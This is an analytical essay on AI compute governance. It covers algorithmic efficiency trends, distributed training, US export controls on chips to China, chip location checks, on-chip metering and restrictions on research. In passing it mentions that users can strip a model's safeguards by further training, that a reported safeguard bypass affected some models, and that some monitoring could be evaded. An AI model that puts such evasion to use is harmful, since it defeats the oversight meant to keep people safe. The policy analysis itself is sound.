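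One H100 running for a year at 35% of peak speed performs about 10²² operations, roughly 1/9,000 of a 10²⁶-operation training run. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a year on that chip will be enough to reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about eight years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about five years. These estimates assume the trend continues until the compute needed has fallen about 10,000-fold, and that new methods save as large a share of compute in small runs as in large ones. Some methods save much less in small runs, so the last part of the decline would probably take longer.

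Distributed training adds to the problem by letting developers combine permitted clusters. Barnett discusses several responses, including asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Inference scaling could make a permitted model dangerous after training, but if this took a great deal of compute, it would have to happen in large clusters that governments already monitor.

He also rates how hard each change would be to undo. Algorithmic progress and new inference methods are almost impossible to reverse because people can't be made to forget them. Distributed training and the spread of untracked chips are difficult to reverse. If someone found a way to deceive the monitoring equipment, governments could fix the flaw or, as a last resort, switch the chips off.

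The argument assumes, among other things, that restraint has to begin before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett reasons that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running a model takes only a few, and that no known method can prove a developer has deleted every copy. A single rack can indeed run a trillion-weight model. The argument also assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough, which is harder to check. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, once completed a whole simulated attack on a company network. That probably falls short of Barnett's definition, but if it doesn't, no government could withdraw the model.

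Barnett also assumes that the supply chain stays concentrated, which he considers easier to ensure than finding chips already sold. Chinese production is growing but does not yet threaten that concentration. He gives no probabilities and no date. He says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That is a reasonable precaution if the early steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, are as light a burden as he believes. The argument is weaker for steps that would impose a large burden today.

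### Export controls under distributed training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan are more optimistic about export controls, which they expect to stay relevant "at least in the foreseeable future". They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce the amount they need. They also argue that large companies can adopt any useful method that small ones invent, and that the best chips are too expensive for most people because the fastest memory makes up nearly half their cost.

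The experiments support these analyses on chips, since a run divided among several sites needs more chips. Decentralised projects have also moved more slowly than their founders hoped. Prime Intellect aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. In 2026, Covenant-72B, the largest pretraining run conducted over the internet to date, roughly matched Llama 2.

The two papers mostly address different questions, with Kryś and colleagues asking who will lead and Barnett asking whether governments can stop everyone. Both warn that a method can leave a Chinese company short of chips and still let a small secret project stay below a reporting limit. They would disagree only if algorithms improved so fast that chips no longer limited anyone who mattered. Kryś and colleagues mention algorithmic progress as another way for capabilities to spread but do not analyse it, so their conclusion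 barely covers that case.

### The dispute over export controls

Congress is deciding how far to tighten the controls. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill: the MATCH Act; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on exports of the best chips into law; and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where their chips are. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection. In November, Reuters described the measures as more likely to pass because of spying allegations involving Nvidia (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

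The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on a belief that ever larger training runs will soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. It argues that progress has stalled, so the main effect of the controls is that American companies lose their largest foreign market to Chinese chipmakers.

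The premise is out of date. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic show faster improvement in 2026, which by the article's reasoning strengthens the case for controls. The other half of the premise, that progress needs the largest possible training runs, is weaker now that Anthropic has revealed how small many of its runs were. The commentary also treats GLM-5 as proof that China can train strong models on domestic chips alone, which nobody has confirmed.

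Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese compute but argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, citing smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy rather than building the best model. The smuggling evidence supports this, since smuggled chips may have made up a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. Its main example of efficiency, DeepSeek, is less convincing, because DeepSeek trained V3 on more than 2,000 Nvidia chips made by TSMC. Spreading AI through an economy also takes many chips for inference, and inference is where Chinese companies are most short of them.

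Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of weights on small Nvidia computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Another group built an image dataset for training software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. Such systems never needed leading-edge chips, so controls on those chips cannot stop them. Gupta and Reddie also argue that officials never defined which harm they wanted to prevent, which made it easy to trade the limits away for commercial reasons. They propose defining weapons by what a system can do and testing for it directly.

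Their examples show that chip controls miss an important class of weapons, but not that they miss every kind. In the British and American tests of attacks on the Chrome browser, the strongest American models did far better than Kimi K3. Large general models therefore matter for at least one dangerous ability, and the countries and companies with the most compute still have the best models.

Defenders of the controls argue that chip scarcity will eventually hold China back. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He considered these totals less important than whether China could gather enough chips for one laboratory. He thought China could match clusters of 100,000 chips, and perhaps 500,000, but that concentrating chips this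 way would fail by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions.

That forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow. If a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a Chinese laboratory needs tens of thousands of H100s to train one. The limit that Harithas expected may then appear in experiments and in serving users, which use most of a leading company's chips, rather than in training. Harithas also expected China to look for algorithms that need less compute.

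*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that critics judge the controls by the wrong standard. It says officials designed the controls to slow and degrade Chinese progress, so a strong Chinese model that arrives late is the expected result. It treats smuggling as a sign that the controls work, because buyers pay high prices for small, irregular batches that are hard to build into large clusters.

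The measured lag of several months fits this view, though smaller budgets could also explain it. The argument about smuggling is harder to defend. By the median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, enough for many large clusters even if only some of the chips ended up together. FDD also attributes DeepSeek's main models to chips bought before the controls or rented abroad, but DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

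American Action Forum takes a middle position. It expects chip controls to delay progress without preventing it, as Western countries' joint restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc did during the Cold War. The formula for capability lag supports the same conclusion.

### Do controls build up a rival supply chain?

The argument over the H20 led to a wider objection, that controls send Chinese orders to Huawei and so create the competitor they are meant to hold back. The Brookings commentary raises the concern that Chinese chipmakers will take over the top of the market.

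FDD replies that China's drive for chip self-sufficiency began before the American controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, while the controls only began to take shape after 2019. The controls deny Chinese factories the tools, memory and design software they need to reach that goal. FDD also expects that if the controls were relaxed, Chinese firms would stockpile and study American chips while continuing to replace them.

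The dates show that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway, but not that it would have moved as fast, and Huawei's fast-rising revenue from AI chips suggests strong demand. The best evidence for FDD's side is that Beijing discouraged purchases even when Washington loosened the rules, because sales that Beijing refuses cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia.

Banning chip exports to China gives Chinese chip factories more customers, while banning exports of chipmaking tools limits how many chips those factories can make. An attempt to slow a rival while keeping its chip industry small therefore relies mostly on controlling tools and memory.

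A separate Chinese supply chain would matter most for verification. Inspectors can track new chips because few factories make them, and most of those factories are in countries allied with the United States. If China made a large share of the world's AI chips, inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation to track them. An agreement with China might provide it, but export controls could not. This is why Barnett's advice to keep the supply chain concentrated supports controls on chipmaking tools.

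### Complements that answer particular weaknesses

**Location checks** address smuggling and the large number of chips without known owners. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as inspections, statements from companies, and signals between a chip and a server at a known place. The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends its signal, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away.

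The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a reader without legal training, points out that the bill would allow "periodic" inspections, which give owners time to move chips back before the inspectors come. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements, and chips already sold abroad would be harder to bring under them.

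**Hardware that measures its own use** would help inspectors tell training from inference and stop owners from understating their runs. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip, are the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, it would fall at least 400-fold before most chips had meters. Even at 1.9-fold a year, the slowest estimate, it would fall more than 30-fold.

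Software that classifies workloads is available now. It recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on cooperative systems, but it does worse when a developer divides training among several cloud companies. Researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise their work.

**Memory limits on unmonitored clusters** are a proposed response to distributed training, because DiLoCo and similar methods need every site to hold the whole model. Barnett prefers these limits to lowering the number of chips an owner may keep, which would bring many more people under surveillance. Pluralis Research's method of dividing a model among machines would get around a memory limit, but so far only for small models.

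**Rules on inference** would cover what happens after training, which training thresholds ignore. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, limit how much inference they buy, or watch for dangerous uses. Ansari finds that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 such mechanisms. However, none is adequate against a state that runs its own models, and users can remove safeguards inside a model by training it further. Chatham House proposes combining training thresholds, limits on inference and checks on cloud customers, but someone who downloads a strong model and runs it on a privately owned rack avoids all three.

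These rules therefore help mainly with models that companies keep on their own servers. The US government has begun to control access to such models directly. The American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyberattack abilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

**Limits on research and publication** are the only proposed measures that directly address algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or helps developers evade verification, and would restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods. They cite the Transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 in one step, as the kind of advance that could undermine an agreement without warning. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of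 people can contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

Chip limits cannot prevent algorithmic progress, because Barnett's earlier count suggests that about half of past algorithmic innovations needed no more than eight H100s. Secrecy already limits the spread of new methods, since leading companies withhold many of theirs, but Chinese developers publish many of their own. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restrictions would also stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviews with scientists would no longer reveal it.
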